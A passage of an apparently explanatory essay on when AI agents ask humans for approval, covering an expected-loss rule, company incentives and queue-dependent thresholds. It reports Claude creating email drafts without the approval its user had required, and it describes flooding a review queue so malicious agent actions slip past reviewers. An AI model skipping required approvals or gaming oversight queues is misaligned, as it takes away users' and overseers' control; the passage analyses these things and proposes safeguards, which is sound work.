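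The fuller expected-loss rule can account for this through the catch rate. Suppose an extra question takes the reviewer 40 seconds, worth $0.67, and raises the catch rate from 13.6 to 50 per cent. If the expected loss is $2.00, the question prevents another $0.73 of harm on average, so it is barely worth asking. If the same command could destroy $50,000 worth of work, the question prevents another $18.20. The 50 per cent figure is an assumption, because Mitchell and colleagues draw their proposals from earlier research and don't test them on agents.

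This argument supports a longer decision time, but it rarely supports a longer response delay. The colleague at the shop spent 45 minutes in a meeting, not thinking about the release. A delay can help if the user notices a mistake in the meantime and withdraws the request, which a company could count as harm prevented. Complaints alone can't show whether a pause is useful, because people may dislike designs that stop them from relying too much on AI, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge.

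### Companies that benefit from fewer prompts

OpenAI and Anthropic publish much of the evidence that approval prompts burden users, and both have a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping. Either could exaggerate how much users lose by waiting to justify removing an approval step.

A product can also skip an approval step without telling the user. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to require approval before creating email drafts, but it sometimes created them without asking. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, and many users would be glad to have one fewer prompt. But Michael and Roesner had chosen to be asked, and the only other settings were to always allow the action or to block it.

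Makers can also have an incentive to ask too often. As Böhme and Grossklags pointed out, they can then blame the user who approved the action.

Leaving the wait out of the rule wouldn't remove either incentive. A company that loses customers because of its prompts can still cut the prompts and give another reason. If it has to publish how long users wait, how much weight it gives the wait and the reviewer's catch rate, outsiders can at least check whether the time saved was worth the protection lost.

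### Thresholds that rise with the queue

If the threshold depends on the current wait, as it does in *Queue & AI*, slow reviewers get fewer requests, so they could reduce their workload by taking longer to answer. An attacker could also flood the queue with harmless requests until the threshold rises above the risk of a malicious action. The reviewer might then never see that action, whereas in the attack simulated in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a tired reviewer approves it.

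A company could prevent this by basing the threshold on the wait in a properly staffed queue. If actual waits were longer, it would have to add reviewers or send reminders instead of letting riskier actions through.

It could also require approval for some actions regardless of the wait. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* applies a similar minimum in its assessments, and an agent that fails a safety requirement can't get a profile however well it performs on average. At the shop, deleting the live customer database could always require approval, but whether the agent has to ask before installing a testing library could still depend on the length of the queue.
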